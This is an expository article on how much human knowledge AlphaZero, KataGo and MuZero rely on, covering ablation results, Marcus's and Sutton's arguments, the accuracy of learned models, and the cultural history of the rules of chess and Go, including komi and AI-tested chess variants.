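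### The exploration noise

The search hardly ever tries a move to which the network gives almost no probability. To make it explore such moves, both programs mix random noise into the probabilities at the root:

P(a) = 0.75 p(a) + 0.25 η(a)

The noise η divides a total of 1 at random among the legal moves, following a Dirichlet distribution. The parameter α controls how evenly the total is split, with a smaller α concentrating it on fewer moves. AlphaZero used an α of 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go.

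The main text of the AlphaZero paper describes this as scaling "in proportion to" the typical number of legal moves, whereas the methods section gives inverse proportion. The numbers fit the methods section. If there are about 33 legal moves in chess, 67 in shogi and 333 in Go, then α times the number of moves is about 10 in every game. For n legal moves, a rough measure of how many of them share the noise (the inverse of the average sum of squared shares) is

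(nα + 1)/(α + 1).

This gives about 8 moves in chess, 10 in shogi and 11 in Go, so the three settings produce similar exploration. If Go used the chess setting, the noise would be spread over about 78 moves. A typical move would then gain only 0.25/78, or 0.3 percentage points, instead of about 2.3, and the search would seldom follow it up. If chess used the Go setting, about two moves would get nearly all the noise.

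Choosing α therefore required knowing roughly how many moves each game offers, which takes hardly any expertise because a computer can count legal moves. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a program called KataGo that automates the choice by setting α to 0.03 × 361/N, where N is the number of legal moves in the current position.

### Removing some of the knowledge

A Go board has the same rotational and reflective symmetries as a noughts-and-crosses board. AlphaGo Zero used them in training, by adding the rotated and reflected versions of each position to its data, and in the search, where the network evaluated a randomly chosen version of each new position. *Truth From Zero*, a blog post from December 2017, lists "some symmetry properties of the board" along with the rules as part of the program's input. Chess and shogi have no such symmetry, so the AlphaZero team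 dropped both uses, even for Go. AlphaZero still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

A program can therefore do without the symmetry, but the match does not show how much the symmetry is worth, because the two runs differed in other ways:

| | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | AlphaZero, Go run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 21 million |
| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 4,096 |
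| Simulations per move in self-play | 1,600 | 800 |
| Network that plays the games | Best so far; a new one must win over 55% | Always the latest |
| Search settings | Tuned for Go | The same for all games, except the noise |

Both runs took 700,000 training steps, but AlphaZero played more than four times as many games, so it may have made up for the missing symmetry with experience, as the noughts-and-crosses program with the full table would have to. The margin is also modest enough that two equally strong players would produce a result at least this lopsided in about one match out of 18. AlphaZero did not play the much stronger 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

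The AlphaZero team encoded each chess move as the square the piece leaves and one of 73 ways of moving: 56 combinations of direction and distance, 8 knight's moves and 9 promotions to a piece other than a queen. This makes 64 × 73 = 4,672 possible outputs, arranged as an 8 × 8 grid with 73 outputs per square. The team also tried a plain list of moves with no spatial arrangement, for both chess and shogi. With the list, the final strength was almost the same, and training was slightly slower.

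Network design made a much larger difference than either of these. The AlphaGo Zero team trained four networks on the same two million self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo's older convolutional design with a *residual* network, in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers, added over 600 Elo points. Using one network for both moves and values, instead of two, added about 600 more.

The residual design came from image recognition, where researchers had developed it through experiments. It is not among the four items of domain knowledge because it would not need to change for a different board game. Other choices that carry over between games are also easy to miss. *ELF OpenGo* identified several important settings that DeepMind's description of AlphaZero had left ambiguous.

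To test what human games would have added, DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on games between human amateurs. This network predicted professionals' moves better (54.3% correct, against 49.0% for the self-taught network), but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. The self-taught network had never seen a human game, and nothing in its loss rewarded agreement with people. It probably matched the professionals' moves so often because both were searching for good moves.

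The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design and learning algorithm but started from human moves and used handcrafted features. This suggests that the human material was unnecessary and possibly harmful. The result doesn't establish harm, because Master also used a more complicated search.

### Marcus's critique and the replies

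Marcus accepted the results but disputed what they meant. He argued that DeepMind's programs had all three of the built-in parts in his formula: algorithms, representations and knowledge. Programmers wrote the tree search, which supplies both an algorithm and a way of representing the future as a tree. They also chose convolution, and Marcus said he would be "astonished" if a version without something similar learned as well in a comparable time. They supplied the rules, the shape of the board and the symmetries, and even leaving the symmetries out for chess presumably took human knowledge. The AlphaGo Zero team also included Fan Hui, a four-time European Go champion, and ten people who had co-written the previous AlphaGo paper.

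Marcus's most specific argument compared AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind agent that learned to play Atari games. That agent received the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick actions. Its programmers gave it no rules, no representation designed for a particular game, no extra data from symmetries and no tree search. Marcus considered the lack of tree search the most important difference. He assumed that the Atari agent could not master Go, and concluded that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to the additional structure. He suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari agent on Go and not reported the failure, but he offered no evidence.

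The conclusion is plausible, especially since AlphaGo Zero was 2,130 Elo points stronger with search than without it. But it rests on a comparison across different games, without an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time. Marcus called his positive argument, that AI needs more built-in structure, the weaker part of his paper.

DeepMind's claim is defensible if read narrowly. Silver and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that AlphaGo Zero had "no knowledge of the domain beyond basic rules". Tree search is not knowledge of the domain in this sense, because it also works in chess. AlphaZero used the same algorithm, network architecture and settings for three games, except for the noise setting, which supports this distinction. But the phrase "without human knowledge" in the title of the AlphaGo Zero paper is not restricted to the domain, and Marcus's objection to that broader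 claim succeeds.

The narrow definition also leaves out anything that suits all three games equally well. In chess, shogi and Go, two players with opposed interests take turns, both see the whole board, and nothing depends on chance. A search that uses exact rules suits such games well. Marcus concluded only that DeepMind's methods probably suffice for games of this type, and the AlphaGo Zero team had described their method as "most directly applicable" to them.

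Within that class, a programmer has to add little for each new game. *Polygames*, by Cazenave and colleagues, lists three things that its system needs: code for the effects and rewards of each move, an encoding of positions, and a mapping from moves to places in a grid. The system beat top human players at the board games Hex and Havannah.

Marcus also complained that AlphaZero would have to retrain from scratch to play on a board of a different size, which a human would not. KataGo later removed much of this limitation. Wu varied the board size, from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19, and some of the rules during training, and a single network learned to play all the variants. But Wu chose the range of variants, and the network needed inputs and layers designed to handle them.

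Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, responded differently to the general argument. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods which can use more and more computation eventually work best. In his view, building in human knowledge helps at first, but the benefits level off and the knowledge can hinder further progress. Computer Go was one of his main examples. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human understanding of the game to avoid search, and that effort proved "irrelevant, or worse" once search was applied on a large scale. He recommended building in only methods for finding knowledge, and gave symmetries as an example of what to leave out.

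Sutton treats search as one of the general methods that made the success possible, whereas Marcus treats it as evidence of built-in structure. Neither denies that people wrote the search, but they disagree about whether a method of finding good moves counts as knowledge. The tree search contains no facts about Go strategy or how people play. It does assume that an agent can calculate exactly what its actions will lead to, which is true in board games but rarely elsewhere.

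AlphaZero's success without the symmetries supports Sutton's argument, but its use of convolution is harder to reconcile with it. He praised modern vision systems for using "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", yet these are assumptions about space, which he also wanted to leave out. He still has the same aim, and has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

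Later writers describe the DeepMind programs differently. *Leveling the Playing Field*, by Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), reported the *tabula rasa* claim together with Marcus's objection. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) has a preface, dated 2020, in which computers "teach themselves to play Chess and Go". *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) credits AlphaZero with a "self-play learning framework". Both 2026 descriptions are about how the programs learn, and neither is a claim of zero knowledge.

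### How much Go knowledge saved in KataGo

KataGo provides the best measurement of how much knowledge of Go helps. Like AlphaZero, it starts from random play and uses no human games, but Wu gave the network extra inputs. These show how many *liberties* a group of stones has (the empty points next to it, without which it is captured), which areas are provably safe, and whether a player can capture stones in a *ladder*, a series of forced moves that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training, possibly because a network with 3 × 3 filters needs many layers to connect distant parts of the board. Wu also included two small shortcuts that end finished games sooner.

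KataGo's network had to predict the winner, the final score and which player would own each point on the board. A program can calculate all three from the rules, but choosing to train on the last two depends on understanding that the result of a Go game is a sum over many points. If a player loses because of a mistake in one corner, the ownership of the points shows where the mistake was, while the result alone does not. The network should therefore need fewer games to correct its predictions.

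Wu removed one component at a time, trained again for about two days, and compared each run with the full version. The last column gives the factor by which training takes longer without the component:

| Component removed | Elo rating | Training time to reach the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | × 1.55 |
| Predictions of ownership and score | 1,139 | × 1.65 |
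| Layers that combine information from the whole board | 1,153 | × 1.60 |
| Mixture of long and short searches | 1,242 | × 1.37 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1,255 | × 1.30 |
| Forced exploration, with correction of the targets | 1,276 | × 1.25 |

The Go-specific inputs and shortcuts thus saved about 35% of the training (1 − 1/1.55). If the factors multiply, including the predictions of ownership and score would raise the saving to about 61%. The four more general improvements make training about 3.6 times as efficient, and all six together make it about 9.1 times as efficient.

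KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo with about one-fiftieth of the computation (1.4 GPU-years against 74). Wu thought that the factor of 9.1 was probably an underestimate, because several of the improvements were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended, and that differences in infrastructure and implementation explained some of the rest of the fifty-fold gain. On these figures, the hand-written inputs made a noticeable but small contribution to that gain.

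The built-in knowledge also saved time but wasn't necessary for success, since AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without it. The runs were too short to test Sutton's claim that such knowledge eventually holds a program back. But predicting ownership and score was still helping at the end, when the programs had reached roughly professional strength.

General and Go-specific improvements are also hard to separate. The layers that combine information from the whole board may be especially useful in Go, where the rule against repetition can link fights in distant parts of the board. Mixing long and short searches produces more finished games, which helps the network learn to predict winners. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a study that took up several of KataGo's ideas, warns that their value depends on the game, because chess may benefit more from extra well-searched positions than from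 extra finished games.

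## MuZero: learning the rules instead of being given them

AlphaZero searched with exact rules, but DeepMind's next program, MuZero, plans with a dynamics model that it learns from its own games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero "without any knowledge of the game rules". A chart in *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) shows the program needing no human data, domain knowledge or known rules.

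MuZero's planner works without a copy of the rules, but people wrote the program that applied the rules to every move MuZero actually played.

### The three learned functions

MuZero has three functions, all of them neural networks that train together:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The *representation function* h turns the observations so far, such as the latest board positions, into a block of numbers called a *hidden state*. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The *prediction function* f, like AlphaZero's network, gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. To plan, the program applies h once to the real position and then applies g wherever AlphaZero would apply the rules.

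Suppose MuZero is learning noughts and crosses and has stored the game from the first section, in which X takes squares 0, 1 and 2 while O takes 3 and 4. Training might start from the position after the first two moves, which h encodes. The function g then receives the remaining moves (1, 4 and 2) one at a time. After each move, f has to predict that X won and which moves the search favoured at that point in the real game. The network doesn't receive the board again after the starting position, so to predict that X will play 2, it needs a hidden state that somehow reflects X's two marks in the top row.

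Training reduces the total error over the starting position and K imagined steps:

l = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

The three parts in brackets compare the predictions with the reward the program received (u), the result (z) and each move's share of the search (π). The last part penalises large parameters, as in AlphaGo Zero. Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5. In board games they left out the reward part, because only the final result counts.

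This formula never compares a hidden state with the real board. The hidden state can therefore leave out anything that doesn't affect the predictions, such as the exact arrangement of stones in a corner that neither player can still change, and it can encode the rest in any form. Researchers call a model *value-equivalent* if it predicts the same total reward as the real environment for the same actions, regardless of its internal states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a deliberate kind of error, in which the model is right about value even when it is wrong about what the agent would observe.

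Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, proved that a learner that predicts future costs can find a nearly optimal controller for a classical control problem, in which a system responds linearly to its inputs and the controller receives only noisy measurements. The learner's hidden states match the best estimates of the real states only up to a rotation or reflection, because rotating the states can leave the costs unchanged. They also found that predicting a single step ahead may leave the states before and after the step in mismatched coordinates, which is a reason to predict several steps, as MuZero does. The learner still received the true cost at every step.

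### What replaced the rules in the search

AlphaZero's search used the rules in three places, and Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced each of them:

1. **The position after a move.** AlphaZero calculated it exactly. MuZero uses the next hidden state from g.
2. **The legal moves.** AlphaZero removed illegal moves everywhere in the search tree. MuZero removes them only at the root, which is the real current position. Deeper in the tree it relies on the network, which quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.
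3. **The end of the game.** AlphaZero stopped at a finished game and used the true result. MuZero's search can continue past the end, and the network should keep predicting the same result, because training treats a finished game as a state that never changes.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examined such search trees in Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. The trees contained impossible positions, including stones on occupied points and moves after a win. In one tree, White completed a row of five after Black had won, but this did not affect the predicted value. On average, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves beyond the end of the game.

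### What people still supplied

| What people supplied | Details | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Game program | Updates the board after each real move and ends the game | Rules |
| Legal moves | A list at the root of every search | Rules |
| Final score | −1, 0 or 1 | Reward |
| Encoding of positions | Grids for the last 8 positions in Go and shogi, and the last 100 in chess | Representation |
| Encoding of moves | Grids, such as eight for a chess move | Representation |
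| Search and network design | Monte Carlo tree search; convolutional residual networks | Architecture |
| Exploration noise | AlphaZero's setting for each game | Selection and evaluation |

MuZero's encodings of positions and moves contain some information about the rules of chess. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the chess network 100 past positions instead of eight so that it could predict draws correctly. The 50-move rule for draws spans 100 positions, since both players move, so they chose an input that suited a rule the program was supposed to discover. One of the eight grids that encode a chess move shows whether the target square is on the board. The dynamics function receives this grid for imagined moves too, so a little information about legality reaches the search below the root.

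Elsewhere, the team deliberately kept such knowledge out. The search needs values on a common scale, and the simplest way to get one is to divide by the game's highest possible score. Because that score would have been prior knowledge about the game, they scaled values using the lowest and highest found in the current search tree instead.

The list of legal moves may also be unnecessary. Replying to a reader of his blog post *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser (2020) wrote that a program free to make illegal moves will learn that they have a low value. But someone would then have to write the environment's response to an illegal move, such as declaring the game lost, so the same rule would enter through the reward.

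### Playing strength

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and played slightly better in Go, although its network had only 16 residual blocks to AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari video games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, its median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best previous program. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 games.

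MuZero scored 0 in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human tester scored 4,753. Points are rare in this game, and a model that learns only from rewards, values and search results has almost nothing to learn from until the agent scores. What MuZero learns about how an environment works therefore depends on the reward as well as on what it observes.

Longer searches in Go provide the best evidence that the planner can work without being given the rules. During training, MuZero searched for about 0.1 seconds per move. When the team gave the trained program up to 10 seconds, it improved as much as AlphaZero did with the exact rules. In the 2020 announcement, Schrittwieser and colleagues extended the search to 50 seconds and reported a total gain of over 1,000 Elo points. In Atari, however, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, which the team thought might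 be because the model was less accurate.

### How accurate the learned model is

A model can support strong play without being accurate everywhere. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game *Breakout*. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the rewards that the model predicted (r) with the rewards that the environment actually gave (u):

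error = |Σₖ₌₁ʰ γᵏ⁻¹ (uₜ₊ₖ − rᵏ)|

The error was close to zero for short sequences but grew with length, even for actions the agent would normally choose. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of four actions (eight in the pole task). The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its value. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can discover, because the search is unlikely to pursue a good strategy if the model's estimate of its value is too low.

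Jinke He and colleagues also had the agents plan without the learned move probabilities, so the search treated all actions as equally promising. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in the spacecraft task and in *Breakout*, and in the pole task it worked much less well than planning with the real simulator. When they restored the probabilities, planning improved on the agent's choices without planning in the pole and spacecraft tasks. They concluded that the probabilities keep the search on sequences of actions that the model predicts well. Their test was harder than MuZero's normal planning, because they had replaced the value network with random continuations to isolate the model.

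MuZero's model is reliable mainly for the kind of play that produced its training data, so MuZero doesn't learn the rules in the usual sense. A rulebook determines what follows from a foolish move as exactly as what follows from a good one.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried MuZero with a breadth-first search, which examines every action regardless of its probability. Performance collapsed even when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, so the value estimates, and not just the model, must have been poor for unusual actions. With MuZero's normal search, using the real simulator in the final test raised scores by a median of only about 2 percentage points. Planning was most useful during training. Agents that planned only at that stage reached 90% of full MuZero's performance, while agents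 that looked just one step ahead reached 47%.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested agents on new mazes in a simplified version of *Pac-Man*. Planning with the exact simulator helped somewhat, but it did not make up for the agents' lack of experience with similar situations. Their scores levelled off far below what training directly on those mazes would have achieved.

Guei and colleagues trained small versions of MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. To examine the hidden states, they added a decoder, a network that turns those states back into pictures of the board or screen. In the board games, the pictures were accurate for the first few imagined moves but blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball soon blurred or vanished.

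The errors grew with depth in all five games, but the search partly compensated for them. It averages the values of many positions, so overestimates and underestimates in Go tended to cancel out. Longer searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but in *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man* play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations, presumably because the errors no longer cancelled out.

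Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's better models in board games to the simpler observations in those games. If so, the human-made encoding helped MuZero learn the rules, because it presents each stone as a separate number on a grid. But board games also work differently from Atari games, which could also explain the better models. A fairer test would be to train MuZero on Go from camera images of the board, but none of these studies did that.

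### Does learning the rules remove the dependence on them?

With 800 simulations per move, AlphaZero applies the rules about 800 times for each move it plays. With MuZero, only the environment applies them, once per move. MuZero's planner also doesn't need an environment that lets it try a move and take it back. MuZero is therefore useful where each interaction takes substantial resources, as *OptionZero* (2025) notes, and a programmer can connect it to a new game without giving the search a simulator.

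The same human-written rules still determine what MuZero learns. If the programmer made a mistake in how bishops move, AlphaZero and MuZero would both learn the wrong game. MuZero gets its knowledge of the rules from millions of examples of them in action instead of from a function that its search can call.

OthelloGPT is a simpler example of this, with no reward or search. This language-model-style network learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of random legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that it achieves over 99% accuracy without being given explicit rules, and that it represents the board internally. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that its internal activity also distinguishes three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap an opposing disc, and playing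 out of turn. The training used no human games, but the program that generated the legal moves had to contain the rules.

People also need the rules to check what a model has learned. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) tests whether a model can work out the exact position from a list of legal chess moves, including randomly chosen ones. The researchers can score every answer because they have the rules.

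Every learner depends on some environment, but when looking for human knowledge, it matters whether people determined how that environment behaves, as they did in chess.

### When the environment is the physical world

MuZero's approach could remove the most human knowledge in physical settings such as robotics, because no person wrote the laws of motion. If a robot learned a dynamics model from its own movements, its knowledge of how objects fall and slide would come from nature, and little human knowledge would enter through the rules. The 2020 announcement lists robotics and industrial systems among the hoped-for applications.

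Human knowledge would still enter through the other channels. Someone has to decide what counts as success and how to measure it, because the physical world has no built-in score. People also choose the sensors and the possible actions, and decide when an attempt ends and how to set up the next one.

Learning would also be much slower. MuZero used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at the normal 60 frames per second. Training took 12 hours because the games are programs that can run fast and in parallel. Another version, MuZero Reanalyze, needs less new data because it repeatedly searches stored games. It used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median score of 731%. A single robot would have to run for all 39 days without breaking down, and Schrittwieser points out that the real world cannot be reset to an arbitrary state.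 Exploring would also be riskier, because the model is least reliable for unfamiliar actions, and a robot may damage something while trying them.

Randomness causes a further problem. MuZero's original dynamics function always predicts the same next state for a given state and action. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that such a model can be good enough to predict values one step ahead even in a random environment. But they also proved that MuZero's training formula can give wrong values when the model itself produces random outcomes.

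Suppose a robot's grip has an equal chance of holding, with a value of 1, or slipping, with a value of 0. The model may predict that the grip holds when it actually slipped, and training then lowers the value of a firm grip. Over many attempts, the formula moves the values of both outcomes towards 0.5, even if the model predicts the odds perfectly. Voelcker and colleagues recommend a corrected formula for the model and a separate, standard method for learning the values.

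These drawbacks are a strong reason to train in a simulator instead, but then people are again writing the dynamics. Guei and colleagues list extensions of MuZero that include simulated physics and video compression, where the environment is still a program.

A physical environment may also contain people. If their reactions affect the reward, an accurate value-equivalent model has to predict the consequences of those reactions. A system could then learn about human behaviour from its own experience, without any records of what people do.

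## The rules of chess and Go as products of human culture

People made the rules of the board games that AlphaZero and MuZero learned, and revised them over centuries. Some of their reasons concerned the players, such as how long people will sit at a board and how many draws they will tolerate. If the rules preserve traces of those reasons, a program that receives only the rules still receives some information about people.

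### How chess got its present rules

Chess probably began in India in the 6th century and reached Europe through Persia and the Muslim world. In shatranj, the Persian form of the game, the forerunner of the queen moved one square diagonally, and the forerunner of the bishop jumped exactly two. Each had at most four moves available. Players in Spain gave the queen its modern move in the 15th century. A queen can now have up to 27 moves and a bishop up to 13. Francesc Vicent published the first treatise on the new game in Valencia in 1495.

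The bishop's move was known for some three hundred years before it became part of standard chess. A piece in courier chess, played on an 8 × 12 board from about the 12th century, already moved this way. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, relate such changes to how uncertain the result remains during a game. Modern rules emphasise this uncertainty, which makes the game more entertaining.

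The fifty-move rule has to do with human stamina. A player may claim a draw if neither side has captured a piece or moved a pawn in the last 50 moves. Without this rule, a player who cannot win could play on until the opponent got tired. Shatranj had a limit of 70 moves. Ruy López introduced the limit of 50 in a 1561 book, and later writers argued for limits of 24 and 60.

People once believed that 50 moves were enough to win any winnable endgame. In the 20th century analysts found exceptions, and FIDE, the international chess federation, allowed extra moves for them. Computers then found many more, and FIDE stopped allowing extra moves in 1992. By 2008 the longest known case needed 517 moves just to reach a simpler winning position. In correspondence chess, where players don't have to sit at a board for the whole game, they can use a computer database to claim a win that would take more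 than 50 moves, once seven or fewer pieces are left in total.

The limit in chess's fifty-move rule is a compromise between how many moves a player may need to win and how long people are willing to play. It shaped the inputs DeepMind chose for AlphaZero and MuZero.

### Komi in Go

Komi compensates White for moving second. *The forgotten equivalent komi system*, a forum post, mentions a game with 5 points of komi in 1853, but Japanese professionals adopted komi only gradually from the 1920s, and some resisted it. *The 1st Honinbo title match* describes a tournament that began in 1939 and used a komi of 4.5 points in the rounds that selected the finalists. The finalists played without komi because one of them, Kato Shin, strongly disliked it. Black won all six games, so the match was a tie, and Sekiyama Riichi took the title on his earlier results.

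A Japanese tournament first raised komi to 5.5 points in 1955. Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main Go association, later surveyed about 15,000 tournament games from 1996 to 2001 and found that Black had won 51.86% of them (*History of Topics 2002*, 2002). A sample of this size would rarely be off by more than 0.8 percentage points, so luck does not explain Black's lead. The association's directors voted to raise komi to 6.5. Korea was making the same change, and China had just moved to 7.5 because its way of counting has no equivalent of 6.5. Nihon Ki-in extended the new komi to its amateur tournaments from January 2003.

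Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2005* (2005) reported that White had won 49.48% of 1,042 recent games and suggested that the reform had achieved its goal. The sample was too small to show this, because chance could have moved the figure by three percentage points either way. A later table in sorin's forum thread *The size of komi* covers 58,559 Japanese games from 2003 to 2017, of which Black won 50.65%. The extra point for White had therefore reduced Black's share of wins by about 1.2 percentage points, and another point would probably have given White an advantage about as large as the one Black still had.

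The fair value also depends on how people play. John Fairbairn, another participant in the thread, reported that Black wins over 56% of very fast games and that White has a slight lead outside Japan. The choice of komi is partly a matter of taste, too. A komi that includes half a point prevents most ties, but *History of New Zealand Rules of Go* explains that New Zealand moved from 5.5 to 6 and then to 7, partly because players felt that perfect play should give a draw.

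Still, komi depends mostly on the game itself. On a 7 × 7 board, KataGo's opening books put the best komi at 9 points under Chinese or Tromp-Taylor scoring and 8 under Japanese scoring, and a program can work out these values without human games. People contributed the wish for an even contest and, on the full board, an estimate of komi based on their own results.

### Do the surviving games fit human minds?

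Players tend to drop a game that is too hard to learn, takes too long or has a predictable result. If they do this for centuries, the games that survive will suit human memory, patience and taste, even if nobody planned it. A Go game of 250 moves at one minute per move takes about four hours. Filling half the points on a 100 × 100 board at that speed would take 83 hours, and few people would finish such a game, though a computer could.

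Some researchers have tried to measure how well a game holds people's interest. *First Results from Using Game Refinement Measure and Learning Coefficient in Scrabble* (2017) describes a measure of the form

√x / t,

where a higher value means a more exciting game, and gives 0.07 to 0.08 as the appropriate range. For board games, x is usually the average number of legal moves and t the length of the game. Chess has about 35 legal moves per turn and lasts about 80 moves, counting both sides, so its value is √35/80 ≈ 0.074. With typical figures of 250 and 208, Go comes to 0.076. This is weak evidence for selection, because a proper test would also need the values of games that people abandoned.

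A good fit between games and people can also arise without selection. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, argue that a tradition can persist because people keep changing what they learn in the same direction. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* gives the example of songs that become simpler over the generations, and warns against concluding that the simple songs won a competition, since each singer may have simplified them a little. Players who half remember a rule could likewise replace it with an easier one, and komi changed because directors voted on it. All of these processes would leave traces of human minds in the rules, so what a program inherits doesn't depend on which of them was at work.

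The Digital Ludeme Project, which ran at Maastricht University from 2018 to 2023 with €2 million from the European Research Council, used computers to study the history of games. Its researchers wanted to put the full range of traditional strategy games into one playable database, reconstruct missing rules, and draw a family tree of games (*Modern Techniques for Ancient Games*, 2021). *Ludii* (2019) introduced their software, which describes each game as a combination of *ludemes*, units of rules and equipment such as a type of board or a way of capturing. The project's report, *AI for Ancient Games*, compares ludemes to DNA and a game's behaviour in play to the traits of an organism, but also quotes the anthropologist Alex de Voogt's objection that there is "nothing genetic about board games".

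*Foundations of Digital Archæoludology* (2019) notes that the finds usually give only a partial picture of how people played. The project therefore looked for reconstructions that were both historically authentic and good games. This is reasonable if the aim is to revive a lost game, but rules chosen partly because they play well are not evidence that ancient games played well. The project also left out games that do not reward strategy, so its database cannot show how common such games once were.

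Records of how people play are much better than records of how the rules changed. In *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023) analysed decades of games by leading players and found that the popularity of some moves is consistent with players copying successful or prestigious peers. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* covers four centuries of Go. Self-play training excludes this part of the culture because it uses no human games.

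### AlphaZero on altered chess rules

Chess players could once find out what a rule change would do only by playing the new game for years. Tomašev and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used AlphaZero instead. They trained it from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants, with the same settings each time. Each trained program then played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. The score for White counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½, so 50% means that moving first gives no advantage:

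| Variant | Rule change | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| No castling | Players may never castle | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| No castling (10) | No castling in the first 10 moves | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Stalemate = win | Stalemating the opponent wins | 53.0% | 51.1% |
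| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also move two squares from the third rank | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may move back one square | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may move sideways one square | 52.8% | 50.5% |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% |

Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No castling and Stalemate = win produced the fewest draws at both speeds and gave White the largest advantages. Pawn one square and Pawn-back were among the variants with the most draws. With more thinking time, every variant had more draws and a smaller advantage for White. Torpedo clearly favours White, but 1,000 games are too few to confirm many of the other differences at one minute per move.

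The researchers also estimated each piece's value by predicting the results of AlphaZero's games from the piece counts. In ordinary chess, with a pawn as 1, a knight was worth 3.05, a bishop 3.33, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5, close to the 3, 3, 5 and 9 that beginners learn. When pawns could move sideways, the values fell to 1.8, 1.98, 2.99 and 5.92. The traditional values therefore follow largely from the rules, and a program can arrive at them without any information about the people who first worked them out.

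AlphaZero learned games that few people had ever played, so it doesn't need the exact rules that generations of players settled on. But the researchers chose small changes that kept the board, the pieces and their starting positions. They adjusted the fifty-move rule in two variants to prevent endless games. Another of the rule changes, counting stalemate as a win, was already a rule in shatranj, an older form of chess. A stronger test would train the same program on rules that no human had selected.

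The experiment also could not show which variants people would enjoy. The team assumed that positions that are hard for AlphaZero may also be hard for people, but said this still needed testing. In a No-castling tournament in Chennai in 2020, 89% of games were decisive, though the players' inexperience with the variant may partly explain this. The researchers relied on Kramnik to judge beauty and interest. He found No castling potentially exciting, but thought that delaying castling for ten moves made the style of play less attractive.

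### Games designed by programs

Programs can also invent games, but people have usually told them what a good game is like. Cameron Browne's program Ludi designed Yavalath, a game played on a hexagonal board in which four in a row wins but three in a row loses. Ludi recombined and altered parts of existing games, and people's judgements of game quality guided its search.

Later systems follow the same pattern with different measures. *Evolutionary Search in the Space of Rules* (2014) describes a program that mixed elements of chess and checkers, scored the resulting games with a formula for entertainment value, and compared the scores with a survey of human players. The measures in *Procedural Content Generation for GDL Descriptions of Simplified Boardgames* (2015) were balance, the influence of strategy, the usefulness of the pieces, the number of possible continuations and the complexity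 of the rules.

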